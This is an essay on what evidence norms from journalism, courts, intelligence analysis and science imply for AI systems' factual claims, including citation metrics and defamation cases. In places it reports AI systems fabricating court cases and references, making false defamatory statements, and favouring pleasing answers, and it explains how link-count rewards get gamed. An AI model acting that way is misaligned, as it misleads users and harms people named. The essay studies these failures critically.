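# Standards of evidence for factual claims by AI systems: what journalism, courts, intelligence analysis and science offer

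## What it means to back a claim with evidence

Standards of evidence are rules about what support a person needs before making a factual claim. Journalists, witnesses in court, intelligence analysts and scientists all work under such rules. AI systems that answer questions in plain language also make factual claims, in very large numbers and mostly without an editor or a judge to check them. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote part or all of about 9% of published US news articles. The paper also makes the older point that nobody has time to master every subject, so everyone depends on what others tell them.

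Seven rules appear in some form across the four professions: name the source, say how you know, get independent confirmation, describe how good the source is, state your uncertainty, show that your method is reliable, and answer challenges and correct errors. How far an AI system could follow these rules, and how anyone would measure whether it did, depends on some distinctions that people blur in everyday talk about "evidence".

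### True, justified, and shown to be justified

An assertion is a statement that someone puts forward as true and for which others can hold the speaker to account. People use assertions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) notes, to share information, coordinate what they do and defend arguments. An evidence norm is a rule about what must stand behind a factual claim, or appear alongside it, before someone properly makes it. (Philosophers have their own debate about the most basic rule of assertion, with knowledge as the leading candidate, but the professions wrote their rules without waiting for the outcome.)

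Whether a claim is true, whether the speaker has good reason to believe it, and whether the speaker has shown anyone that reason are three separate questions. *Concepts of Epistemic Justification* (Alston, 1985) distinguishes being justified, which is a state a person is in, from justifying, which is something a person does. If I see milk on the table, I am justified in believing it is there, even though I have done nothing to demonstrate it. If an unsubstantiated rumour about what a prime minister told his cabinet leads me to believe he will resign, I am not justified, even if he does resign the next day.

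The philosopher Alvin Goldman holds that a belief is justified by the process that produced it, and he leaves open whether the person who holds the belief can give any justification for it. Marchal and colleagues adopt a similar view, on which an AI system can produce justified outputs without understanding truth, provided it reliably tracks the truth. Even if that is right, it only explains how the outputs can be justified. If a reliable system gives no reasons, its reader is in the position of someone relying on a stranger's word.

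Most evidence norms are about showing the basis for a claim, because the audience cannot look inside the speaker's head. But the speaker need not show everything to everyone. A reporter with a confidential source, for example, may have to tell a supervisor the source's name but give readers only a description.

A source supports a claim when a careful reader would agree that the claim is true according to the source. A supported claim can still be false, since the source may be wrong.

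The difference between good reasoning and true conclusions matters in practice to anyone who checks claims. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) warns that an analyst can do meticulous work "and be completely wrong", while a careless one can be completely right. The committee's staff therefore tried to ignore what inspectors had found after the war until they had judged whether the evidence available at the time supported the pre-war claims. They left the comparison with post-war findings for a second phase.

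### Four professions and their enforcers

A news reporter writes for the public, or for paying clients who may trade on the story within seconds, and is under pressure to be fast. Reuters' *Standards & Values* puts accuracy first: "It's better to be late than wrong." Editors do most of the enforcement. At Reuters, a story that rests on one anonymous source needs special authorisation, and a supervisor with legitimate editorial grounds can ask the reporter who the source is. The agency publishes corrections, and a photographer who alters the reality of an image can lose their job. Nearly all of this happens inside the company, so readers see only the story and perhaps a correction, and have to trust that the rest was done properly.

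A witness testifies to a judge or jury, usually months or years after the event, and lying under oath is a crime. The judge decides what the jury may hear, and opposing counsel then questions the witness in open court, with every incentive to find weaknesses in the testimony. Journalism, intelligence analysis and science don't routinely pay someone to attack a claim in front of the people who must decide whether to believe it. Questioning witnesses this way is slow and expensive, which is tolerable when a court has only a few disputed facts to settle.

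Intelligence analysts write for the president, senior officials and members of Congress. Their work ranges from short articles in the President's Daily Brief, which appears every morning, to the National Intelligence Estimate, the most formal product of the US agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011) describes a lengthy process in which all the agencies draft and coordinate an Estimate. Readers usually cannot check the sources, which are secret, so the agencies employ product evaluators to do it. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, requires every agency to run a programme that grades finished analysis against the same standards that govern the writing. Federal law, in the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, bars whoever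 is responsible for the community-wide reviews from producing the analysis. An ombuds officer hears complaints from analysts who think a manager has distorted a conclusion.

Scientists write mainly for other scientists, over months or years. Before publication, a journal sends the manuscript to referees, typically two or three specialists, who read the argument and methods closely but seldom see the experiment and often take the data on trust. The stronger check comes later, when other researchers repeat the work or try to build on it and find that it fails. This check has no deadline and may never happen, because much published work attracts no one willing to repeat it.

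### Why the US intelligence rules changed

The American intelligence standards have the most definite origin of the four sets of rules. *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* (Zulauf 2021) traces them to two failures, the missed plans for the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the flawed analysis of Iraq's weapons. Zulauf writes that in both cases analysts relied on faulty or inadequate intelligence and did not challenge their assumptions. He also quotes Robert Cardillo, a senior intelligence official, who said the September 11 inquiry exposed poor sharing of information, while the Iraq inquiry exposed poor analysis. Only the problem of poor analysis bears on evidence norms.

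In October 2002, US intelligence agencies concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, possessed biological weapons and was again making chemical ones. They produced the estimate in about four weeks, though such documents commonly take months. The WMD Commission, which the president appointed to investigate, wrote in its *Case Study* (2005) that "these assessments were all wrong".

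The commission faulted analysts for letting their suspicion of Iraq grow so strong that no fact could count against it. It did not fault the suspicion itself, since Iraq had used chemical weapons before and had deceived inspectors. Iraq had bought high-strength aluminium tubes, and most agencies concluded that they were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts took this as a cover story.

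Nearly everything US intelligence agencies had on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Serious doubts about him arose before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the United Nations, but nobody told Powell. The agencies' 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs also included reporting from another source they already knew was a fabricator, because no uniform rule required anyone to recall a bad report.

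Readers also saw corroboration, meaning confirmation of a claim by a source that does not depend on the first one, where there was none. The WMD Commission found that a series of daily briefs on one topic gave an impression of confirmation even when every report came from the same source. *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), a review by former senior intelligence officers, found that clandestine reports too often described the same source in different ways, so analysts counted one person as several. These descriptions, called source descriptors, are short notes on what makes a source more or less credible, such as its access, motive or age. They are meant to help readers judge a claim, but inconsistent ones made that harder.

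Finally, the estimate did not show policymakers how thin the evidence was. The public version was worse. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, the Senate committee concluded that removing caveats from it misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public.

The WMD Commission looked for political pressure on the analysts and found no evidence of it. It blamed the error on scarce intelligence and poor craft. If that is right, rules about independence alone would not have prevented the error, but rules about sources and uncertainty might at least have made the judgment's weakness visible.

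Congress acted before the commission had reported. A law of December 2004 required finished intelligence to meet standards of "proper analytic tradecraft". The intelligence director's office issued a directive setting out such standards in 2007, replaced it in 2015 and has amended it since. Under the law, reviewers should check whether a product drew on all available sources, described their quality, expressed uncertainty properly, kept evidence apart from assumption and considered alternatives where appropriate. The law's list does not include whether the product turned out to be correct, although the directive does include accuracy among its standards.

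How well the enforcement works depends on the people who invoke it. Zulauf, the ombudsperson from 2018 to 2021, recalls having a signed resignation letter in his pocket when he told the sitting director of national intelligence that the director and other leaders had violated the law. The director let the critical report go out unchanged. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that firings and revoked security clearances are teaching analysts to keep quiet.

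### How an AI system comes to state a fact

The basis of a claim is how the speaker came by it, whether through observation, a document, another person's report, memory or inference. A human witness's claim usually has an identifiable basis, but the basis of an AI system's claim is harder to identify because of how these systems work.

The core of such a system is a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of what came before. Developers train it on a vast body of text by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions improve. In the process, the parameters come to hold a great deal of information about the world. When asked for the capital of France, the model can produce "Paris" without opening any document. This resembles human memory, except that a person can sometimes recall where they learned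 a fact, while the parameters hold no ordinary record linking a fact to the pages it came from.

Many systems add retrieval, a step that fetches documents for the model to use as it answers, much as a person might write with a book open on the desk. If a document only repeats what someone else said, the system's evidence is secondhand or further removed.

A system may also call a tool, such as a calculator, a database or a live feed from a river gauge, and receive the output as text. A gauge reading is about as close as most of these systems get to observation. The model can also make inferences, such as subtracting one retrieved figure from another or guessing next year's figure from the pattern of past years.

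In practice, a single answer can mix these routes. A model that has opened the right page may still supply a date from its parameters because the page lacks one, and a reader can't tell from the sentence where the date came from. The phrase "according to the agency's report" adds a claim about the system's source, which can be false even when the fact it introduces is true. Logs help because they record which pages the system opened and which tools it ran, but they don't establish what the model used from them.

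### Training targets and audit criteria

There are two main places to apply an evidence norm to an AI system: in training and in tests of the finished product. After the first stage of training, developers score samples of the model's output and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The scorer is often a grader model, a language model used to judge another model's output. A training target is a measurable property of outputs that this process rewards or penalises. An audit criterion is a property that an evaluator can check on a finished system, with a stated method and pass mark.

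The intelligence agencies have rough human versions of both audits and rewards. Their reviews of analytic products are audits. Linking compliance with the analytic standards to analysts' pay and careers is much closer to a reward, and in 2022 Congress told the agencies to report how compliance counts towards merit pay, bonuses and promotions, according to the notes to the U.S. Code.

A norm can suit only one of the two uses, training or auditing, partly because they allow different amounts of work per answer. Training needs scores for a very large number of answers, so each score has to be quick and cheap. An auditor can check a few hundred answers and spend an afternoon on a hard one. The Senate Intelligence Committee spent twelve months and reviewed more than 30,000 pages of documents to check pre-war claims about Iraq against the underlying reporting. Checking whether two news stories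 come from the same press release is a smaller task of the same kind, feasible in an audit but awkward to use as a training reward.

Suppose a model is trained to follow a norm of attribution, which means linking a specific claim to a specific source that a reader can find. If the reward simply counts links, the model will learn to produce links, including links to pages that do not support the claim. An auditor can count links with less risk of this, at least until developers start training models to do well on the audit.

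A developer training a model can build exercises in which it controls every document the model sees, so it can often tell when the basis the model states for a claim is false. An outside auditor who gets the answers without the logs has much less evidence for checking this. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of claims at that confidence that prove true. It is hard for both developers and auditors to measure because no single answer can be well or badly calibrated. Measuring it takes many claims with known outcomes, so a forecast about next year can't be counted until its outcome is known.

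### An invented answer about a flood

Suppose a user asks an AI system about a recent flood on the River Velm, which does not exist, and the system replies:

> The March flood on the Velm killed 14 people. Record rainfall caused it. The river's worst earlier flood was in 1974. Another flood of this size is unlikely next year.

The system's logs and a little digging give the history of each claim.

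| Claim | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| 14 people died | A report by the national emergency agency, dated nine days after the flood, which the system opened |
| Record rainfall was the cause | A news story, which the system opened; the story repeats a press release from the company that runs the dam upstream |
| The worst earlier flood was in 1974 | The model's parameters; the system opened no page on the river's history |
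| A similar flood is unlikely next year | The model's own inference; it consulted no published forecast |

The reader gets four short sentences in the same confident tone, without any of the information in the table. All four may be true. The agency's report gives the system a decent basis for the death toll, but the answer doesn't show it. A careful reader would agree that the news story supports the claim about rainfall, but the story relies on a company with an obvious interest in blaming the weather. The date may well be right, but the user can't tell from the answer. In the forecast, "unlikely" might mean one chance in three or one in a hundred. And if the agency finds more bodies and raises its count to 17, the answer in the user's chat history will still say 14.

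## Whether an AI system can owe evidence, and who answers for it

A rule such as "name your source" needs someone to follow it and someone to blame for ignoring it. A reporter or a witness obviously fills both roles. For the four sentences about the River Velm, the candidates are the model, the company that runs it, and the user, who may pass the answer on. Philosophers ask what it takes to make an assertion, while courts have started by asking who made the statement when an answer is false.

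### Knowing, defending and merely believing

Timothy Williamson's account is the strictest of the main ones. Dang and Bright quote it in *Scientific Conclusions Need Not Be Accurate, Justified, or Believed by their Authors* as "assert p only if one knows p". Ordinary conversation gives it some support. People respond to a flat statement with "How do you know?", as if the speaker had claimed to know, and "It's raining but I don't know it" sounds wrong in almost any setting.

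Under Williamson's rule, the system could give the Velm death toll, which came from the agency's report. It should probably not give rainfall as the cause, even if that is true, because the dam company is the only source for it. The 1974 date is harder to judge. On Goldman's view that a reliable process is enough for knowledge, the system may know the date, provided its parameters are reliable about old floods on minor rivers, but few developers could say whether they are. If a company enforced Williamson's rule strictly, its system would often decline to answer.

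On Robert Brandom's account, a speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment to answer for the claim and give reasons for it when asked. Rodney's essay *The Space of Reasons* applies this account to AI and gives the example of a parrot that has learned to say "it's raining" when it rains. The parrot is right about the weather but asserts nothing. By Brandom's standard, the system could say all four things about the Velm if it could defend each one on request or take it back. Developers can build some of that. For example, a system that keeps its logs can retrieve the agency's report when a user asks where the figure of 14 came from. Building a system that remains answerable for what it said is much harder, because a user who returns with a complaint a month later may find a new session with no record of the old one, and perhaps a different model.

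In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2021) think most philosophers have set the standard for assertion far too high. In their view, the basic rule is to say what you believe, and belief takes little confidence. For example, Liam thinks there is a 55% chance that John will bring Indian food, and when asked, says "He'll bring Indian." Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets in a lottery, and a colleague says "It'll be Claire", though her chance of winning is only one in four. A game-show contestant who has just admitted that she doesn't know when the Seven Years' War began still answers "1760", as she should.

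One reply is that these are guesses and predictions, and that real assertions need more support. Mandelkern and Dorst answer that nobody has found a way to separate guesses from assertions without assuming that assertions need more support. They also note that a guess sounds just as odd as an assertion when the speaker adds "but I don't know that". In their view, speakers trade accuracy against informativeness. "Claire will win" is more likely to be wrong than "someone will win", but it is much more useful.

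It is disputed whether language models believe anything, but a developer could use a stand-in for belief, such as letting the system state whichever answer it rates most likely. The system could then state the 1974 date with a confidence of only one in four. That would be a bad rule for most AI answers. Mandelkern and Dorst themselves hold that standards are low for talk about the future because both sides expect little certainty. People who ask who will win a horse race know that nobody can be sure, but a user who asks about a flood that has already happened does not expect the answer to be so uncertain.

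### Can a model assert anything?

All of these accounts take it for granted that someone is speaking. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that with current language models nobody is. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To assert, an entity must produce outputs with a descriptive function, meaning that their job is to match how things are, as a fuel gauge's job is to match the level in the tank.
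2. It must also be possible for those who deal with the entity to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice that runs on norms.
3. Models that have only learned to predict text do not produce outputs with a descriptive function.
4. Models that developers have tuned for correctness, or for sticking to their sources, may produce such outputs, but the people who use them cannot sanction them.
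5. So neither kind of model can assert.

The claim about prediction is plausible. A model that predicts text well has to continue a hoax as convincingly as an encyclopedia entry. Tuning for correctness instead rewards correct answers, but developers reward other things too. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, cite evidence that human raters prefer answers that sound assertive or agree with their own views. A tuned model's output may therefore function partly to please people. That alone doesn't prevent it from being an assertion, since a columnist who writes to please readers still makes assertions.

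The premise about sanctions is more open to attack. A dying man faces no penalty for what he says, yet he plainly asserts things. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that he is the kind of being others can normally hold to account. A critic might also say that training is a sanction, since developers change a model's behaviour in response to its falsehoods. But the people who relied on the false answer don't do the retraining, though they can click a thumbs-down button, which may help to shape a later model. Training serves the same purpose as a sanction if sanctions matter only because they push speakers towards the truth. It doesn't if they matter because they let listeners hold speakers to account, and evidence norms depend heavily on listeners having that power.

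The law could also change who can be sanctioned. In July 2026, Delaware officials unveiled a plan for a legal structure that would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously (Claims Journal, 2026). Such a firm could presumably lose money in a lawsuit, but this leaves open whether the loss would matter to the model running it.

Perhaps, then, a person or a company asserts things through the system, as a minister does through a press officer. Philosophers call this proxy assertion, and Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can use AI systems for it. The idea fits the user well, because someone who pastes the Velm answer into a report under their own name has asserted it and owes the evidence. It fits the company less well, because somebody approved the words the press officer reads out, but nobody at the company saw the Velm answer before the user did. The company is more like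 an employer who tells staff to answer customers' questions as they see fit and then has to stand by whatever they say. But the employee is also a speaker, and can explain afterwards why they gave an answer.

Most accounts of testimony require an intention to communicate, which Bell (2026) presumes current AI systems lack. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, he proposes treating them as if they were human testifiers where that helps to answer a particular question, such as when to defer to them, without claiming that they are. This works well for reliability, because an evaluator can measure the track record of a person or a machine. It helps less with blame, because treating a system as if it could answer for an error doesn't provide anyone who can.

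### Results that their authors doubt

Not every institution needs speakers to believe what they say. Dang and Bright argue that a scientist may properly publish a main result that is false, unjustified by the total evidence and not believed by its author. They imagine a scientist, Zahra, who tests a new hypothesis carefully for months. She argues for it in her abstract although she knows that the existing research counts against it. The referees also doubt the hypothesis but recommend the paper, and later work refutes her. Dang and Bright think she acted as a scientist should.

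Their historical case is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued in print from 1907 to 1912 that X-rays and gamma rays consisted of particles bound in neutral pairs. He knew that most of the evidence favoured waves. In 1910 he wrote privately to his colleague Arnold Sommerfeld that the pair was only the best model he could devise and that he had "no right to claim more". In 1912 an experiment that diffracted X-rays through crystals settled the matter against him.

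One of their arguments for allowing this is the division of labour. If every physicist defended only the theory that the total evidence favoured, nobody would work out the alternatives, and the field would be stuck whenever that theory was wrong. They also argue from the history of science. So many past theories have failed that scientists have reason to doubt their own, and a strict rule would leave them with little to publish.

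A critic could reply that Bragg hedged with phrases such as "almost surely", and so asserted only a weaker claim that he did believe. That defends the belief rule for some of his statements, but not for his letter to *Nature*, in which he wrote of "experimental proof" that gamma rays were material. Still, the licence that Dang and Bright defend covers conclusions, and their argument doesn't excuse an invented measurement.

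The licence also depends on the audience. Dang and Bright say that a different standard applies when scientists address policymakers or the public, as in the reports of the UN's climate panel. So the right standard depends on what the people and institutions that receive a claim will do with it. Specialists expect to argue with a paper, while someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine may take it without questioning the answer. An AI system that suggests hypotheses to a laboratory can reasonably argue for an unlikely one if the laboratory will test it.

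Retrieval makes it easy to mix up these settings. Suppose a system opens the abstract of Zahra's paper and states its conclusion to a patient as fact. The paper supports the claim, but Zahra wrote for colleagues who would test her hypothesis, and the patient won't test it.

### A duty of truth for providers

Wachter and colleagues would put the duty on the company, which avoids the question of whether a model can assert anything. They are concerned with "careless speech", meaning output that is plausible, helpful and confident but contains inaccuracies, misleading references or bias. They worry less about obvious fabrications than about small errors and oversimplifications, which both experts and laypeople may absorb, gradually harming science and education. They found few duties to tell the truth in EU law, and most of those apply only to particular sectors, professions or state bodies.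 They therefore propose a new legal duty for providers of general-purpose models, and of products built on them, to reduce careless speech and to draw on a plural and representative range of sources.

Wachter and colleagues are right that existing law leaves a gap. If the Velm flood killed 41 people and the system gives the death toll as 14, nobody can sue for defamation because the error damages nobody's reputation. But by their own account, the harms of careless speech are hard to measure, so a regulator may be unable to tell whether a provider has reduced them. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as true on disputed subjects. Wachter and colleagues want open, democratic processes for this, which may be slow and would still reject some people's views. A narrower duty, such as requiring that the pages an answer cites support it, would be easier to check and would not require anyone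 to decide what is true.

### False answers in court

Defamation law covers only false statements that harm someone's reputation, but courts already enforce it with penalties. In May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for an AI Overview, the written summary that appears with its search results (LG München I, 2026). The search was for a publisher's online shop plus the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The summary began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and changing company names. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning that concerned a different business and did not mention the publisher.

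Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. The court disagreed, because the overview used its own words and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages made. Users could check the links, but this didn't help Google's case. The court noted that a summary everyone had to verify would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

The court put the burden on Google to show that several damaging factual claims were true. Reviews by unknown customers were not enough, and Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked the claims at all. This comes close to an evidence norm enforced by a court. Google had to answer for the claims even if no one there believed them. The court also observed that the output came from an algorithm and expressed nobody's conviction, which weakened Google's appeal to free speech.

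The ruling is a preliminary injunction, and Security Management reports that Google will appeal. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) sees courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm moving in the same direction under different German laws, though the Frankfurt court accepted liability only in principle. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

In the United States, a public figure suing for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must show this state of mind in the people responsible for the publication. The test fits AI output badly because no employee reads the sentence before it reaches the user.

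Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in 2023. ChatGPT had wrongly told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation, as Lambert recounts in *Defamation in the AI Age*. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge Adams (2026) later explained that the Georgia ruling rested on evidence that OpenAI had shown users warnings and on Walters's failure to show that anyone at the company had reason to expect a false answer.

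Robby Starbuck, an activist, is suing Google over 22 outputs from its AI tools, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. In July 2026 Adams, a Delaware judge, let his case go ahead. At that stage the judge accepts the plaintiff's allegations and asks only whether he could conceivably win, so she did not decide whether Google was liable. His better argument is that he wrote to Google's legal department twice before any of the 22 outputs appeared. If the responsible people read those letters and did nothing, he may be able to prove what they knew.

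Starbuck also says that the chatbot admitted to a deliberate bias against him and to having given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this new way of proving malice. Google objected that Starbuck wants the court to believe a system he accuses of constant falsehood. Adams would not rule out the admission before the parties had exchanged evidence. The admission looks weak, though, because unless the chatbot had access to usage records or design documents, its statements about Google have no better basis than its statements about Starbuck.

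Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, is also suing Google. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, customers cancelled contracts after reading in Google search results that the firm had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general. There had been no such lawsuit. If the court treats Wolf River as a private figure, the company will not have to prove actual malice.

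### What a company can put in the speaker's place

A human professional usually knows where a claim came from, and an editor or opposing counsel can ask. The professional can also lose a job or reputation, and a witness who commits perjury can go to prison. The provider of an AI system can pay damages that would ruin a reporter. It can also publish rules for how honest its models should be, log the pages they open, and compare a draft answer with those pages before the user sees it. The Munich court thought Google could have made that comparison.

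A provider can also take complaints and correct errors if it sets up a process for doing so. When the Munich publisher's lawyers emailed Google, it replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form. They resubmitted the complaint through the form, and about three weeks after the first letter, Google asked for more information.

Legal pressure will also be uneven, because a company that fears lawsuits has good reason to be careful about named people and firms but much less reason to care about a wrong death toll. For a claim like the 1974 date, the provider has no page to check it against and no reporter to ask. It can have the system look up the date or tell the user that the date comes only from the model's training.

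## Naming a source for each claim

The answer about the River Velm took its death toll from an official report but didn't name the report. Naming it would have been easy. Journalists, intelligence analysts and scientists all require attribution in some form, but their rules differ on which claims need a source and which source to name.

### When a claim needs a source

AP, the American news agency, tells its reporters to attribute any disputable fact that the agency did not witness, gather or confirm itself. The attribution goes in the same sentence as the fact, just before or after it. Reporters repeat it later in the story unless the source is already obvious. By implication, reporters don't need to cite a source for a flood they saw themselves, or for an undisputed fact such as that rivers flow downhill.

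The US Intelligence Community's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a directive that binds all the agencies, requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or a judgment, estimate or confidence level depends on one. The endnote gives the source's producer, an identifier precise enough to retrieve the source, the title, the date, any page number, the classification and, unless the main text has one, a source descriptor. Analysts should cite the most original source that presents the information in a usable form. If the source's relevance would not be clear to someone who opened it, the analyst must explain it in the text.

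The directive also lets analysts add a separate list of background reading. They must give a reason for each entry and may not use the list merely to show how much they looked at. Only readers with security clearance see the sourcing, because the agencies remove it before they release a product to the public.

Scientists cite sources to support their claims, but also to point readers to earlier work and to give other researchers credit (Baethge and Jergas, 2025, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*). The same small number in the text marks all of these citations, so a reader who follows one may find proof of the claim or just an early paper on the same topic.

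AP's exemption for facts its reporters witnessed is of little use to an AI system, which witnesses almost nothing. A system that reads a river gauge through a tool should still name the gauge. The exemption for undisputed facts is more useful, because it lets a system say that Paris is the capital of France without a link. A system also needs no new source when it adds up figures it has already sourced or summarises a text the user has pasted in.

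"Disputable" has to cover more than controversial claims, though. Nobody is arguing about whether the Velm's worst earlier flood came in 1974, but few users could say whether the date is right, and someone planning flood defences might rely on it. A sensible rule would be for an AI system to cite a source for anything its user is unlikely to know already and would mind getting wrong. Under that rule, the 1974 date needs a source. The system could search for a page that gives the date and cite it, although the date would not have come from that page. Nobody published the forecast for next year, so the system can cite the records of past floods that it reasoned from and present the rest as its own inference.

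### Four tests for a citation

A good citation passes four tests:

1. The source exists.
2. A reader can find it from the details given.
3. It supports the claim.
4. It is the most original source available.

Suppose the system had linked its claim about record rainfall to the news story it opened. The link works and the story gives rainfall as the cause, but the citation fails on originality because the story repeats the dam company's press release. A link to the press release would have shown the reader at once that the company was blaming the weather.

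The original source depends on the claim. A medical guideline is the original source for the claim that it recommends aspirin for some pregnant women, but the original source for the claim that aspirin works is the trial behind the guideline.

A program can check whether a link opens and whether a quotation appears word for word in the source, but checking whether the source supports a claim requires reading it. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, give the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, linked to a calculus textbook. The textbook page is on the right topic but contradicts the claim, because it defines the series as an infinite sum.

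Leung and colleagues gave eight grader models 624 pairs of claims and citations, many with planted errors. In judging whether the citation supported the claim, the graders scored between 0.65 and 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance. Grader models can therefore do much of the reading, but an evaluator who relies on one has to allow for its mistakes. Checking whether a cited source is the original one is harder still to automate, because the checker must work out whether an earlier source exists that the answer doesn't mention.

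### Measuring support

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, turned the everyday idea of support into a definition. They call a statement "attributable to identified sources" if it meets two conditions:

1. The system provides, along with the statement *s*, some parts *P* of a body of documents, such as a paragraph from an encyclopedia.
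2. An ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*".

The paper's main example is a chatbot that answers a question about George Harrison's first solo album with "he was 25 years old". That sentence is too vague to check on its own, so the evaluator first uses the conversation to expand it into "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A paragraph that gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports the expanded sentence, even though it never states his age, because the definition allows this kind of simple reasoning. The definition also fixes a time for each statement, because "he died over 15 years ago" becomes true only at a certain date.

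Trained annotators who applied the definition reached moderate to high agreement. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left out whether the source is good and whether the statement is true, so the dam company's press release would pass as a source for the claim about rainfall.

Two numbers summarise how well a whole answer cites its sources. Citation recall is the share of claims needing support that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to.

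Take an answer with 10 claims that need support and 12 citations. Six claims have full support, from eight citations between them. A seventh has one citation that backs up part of it. Two more claims carry three citations that don't support them at all, and the last has no citation. If the evaluator counts partial support as support when judging a single citation, then nine of the 12 citations pass:

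- citation recall = 6 / 10 = 0.60
- citation precision = 9 / 12 = 0.75

Precision and recall can both rise without better evidence. If the system deletes the three bad citations, precision rises to 1.0 while recall stays at 0.60. If it also deletes the four claims without full support, recall rises to 1.0, but the shorter answer may leave out something important. An evaluator who decides that two of the unsupported claims are common knowledge would divide by eight instead of 10 and report a recall of 0.75 for the original answer. These problems matter most if a developer uses the scores as a reward.

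### Sources that do not exist

In 2023 two lawyers in New York used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against the airline Avianca. They cited at least six decisions that no court had issued. When the judge and opposing counsel questioned the decisions, the lawyers at first defended them and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of such decisions from around the world. It held about 712 in December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 17 May 2026 it had 1,455. Vaquill, a legal data company, counted 2,184 in the database on 10 October, of which 1,492 were American.

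These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings written with AI contained sound citations. Some entries record only a warning, and most of the American ones (885) involve people representing themselves. Courts are also unusually good at catching invented cases, because opposing counsel has a strong incentive to look them up.

Legal research tools that use retrieval still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The library also quotes a new court rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", which would cover misdescribed cases as well as invented ones.

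Invented references are much rarer in published science, but they are quickly becoming more common. Topaz and colleagues audited biomedical papers for *The Lancet*, looking for references whose titles matched no publication. HealthDay reports that they checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones, or about one in 24,000. The share of papers containing at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

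Fabricated references tend to cluster in a few papers. One paper in the audit had 18 fake references out of 30. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined 50 survey papers about AI and found 13 fabricated references, all in four of the papers. One fabricated reference is therefore a good reason to distrust the rest of the list.

Publishers do not seem to be catching many of these references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that 78.8% of non-existent citations get past the moderators of arXiv, a large site for research papers, though the moderators don't systematically check reference lists. In the *Lancet* audit, publishers had not responded for 98.4% of the affected papers, according to The Decoder.

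Automatic tools for checking whether a source exists raise many false alarms. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 suspicious references in papers on computing education, and a cautious manual check confirmed 30 as fabricated. One of the 30 had the title and venue of a real paper but the wrong authors, all of them prominent in the field. A reader could still find that paper from its title, so it is not always clear whether a source is fabricated or just badly described.

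AI systems invent far fewer citations than they used to. *AI-assisted peer review* describes an early test by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of GPT-3.5's citations were fabricated, against 18% of GPT-4's. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested seven deep-research agents, which run many searches and then write a report with citations. Each agent searched five times for older papers on a heart protein, and five of the seven never invented a paper. The best agent found only about 54% of the papers that experts had chosen, so a list of real sources can still leave out nearly half the evidence.

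### Sources that a reader cannot find

A model can avoid inventing sources by being vague. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, two reviewers classified every citation that five systems gave in answers about a children's operation. All 47 citations from OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, were verifiable. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 40 citations and fabricated none, but 34 were general mentions of guidelines without enough detail to look up.

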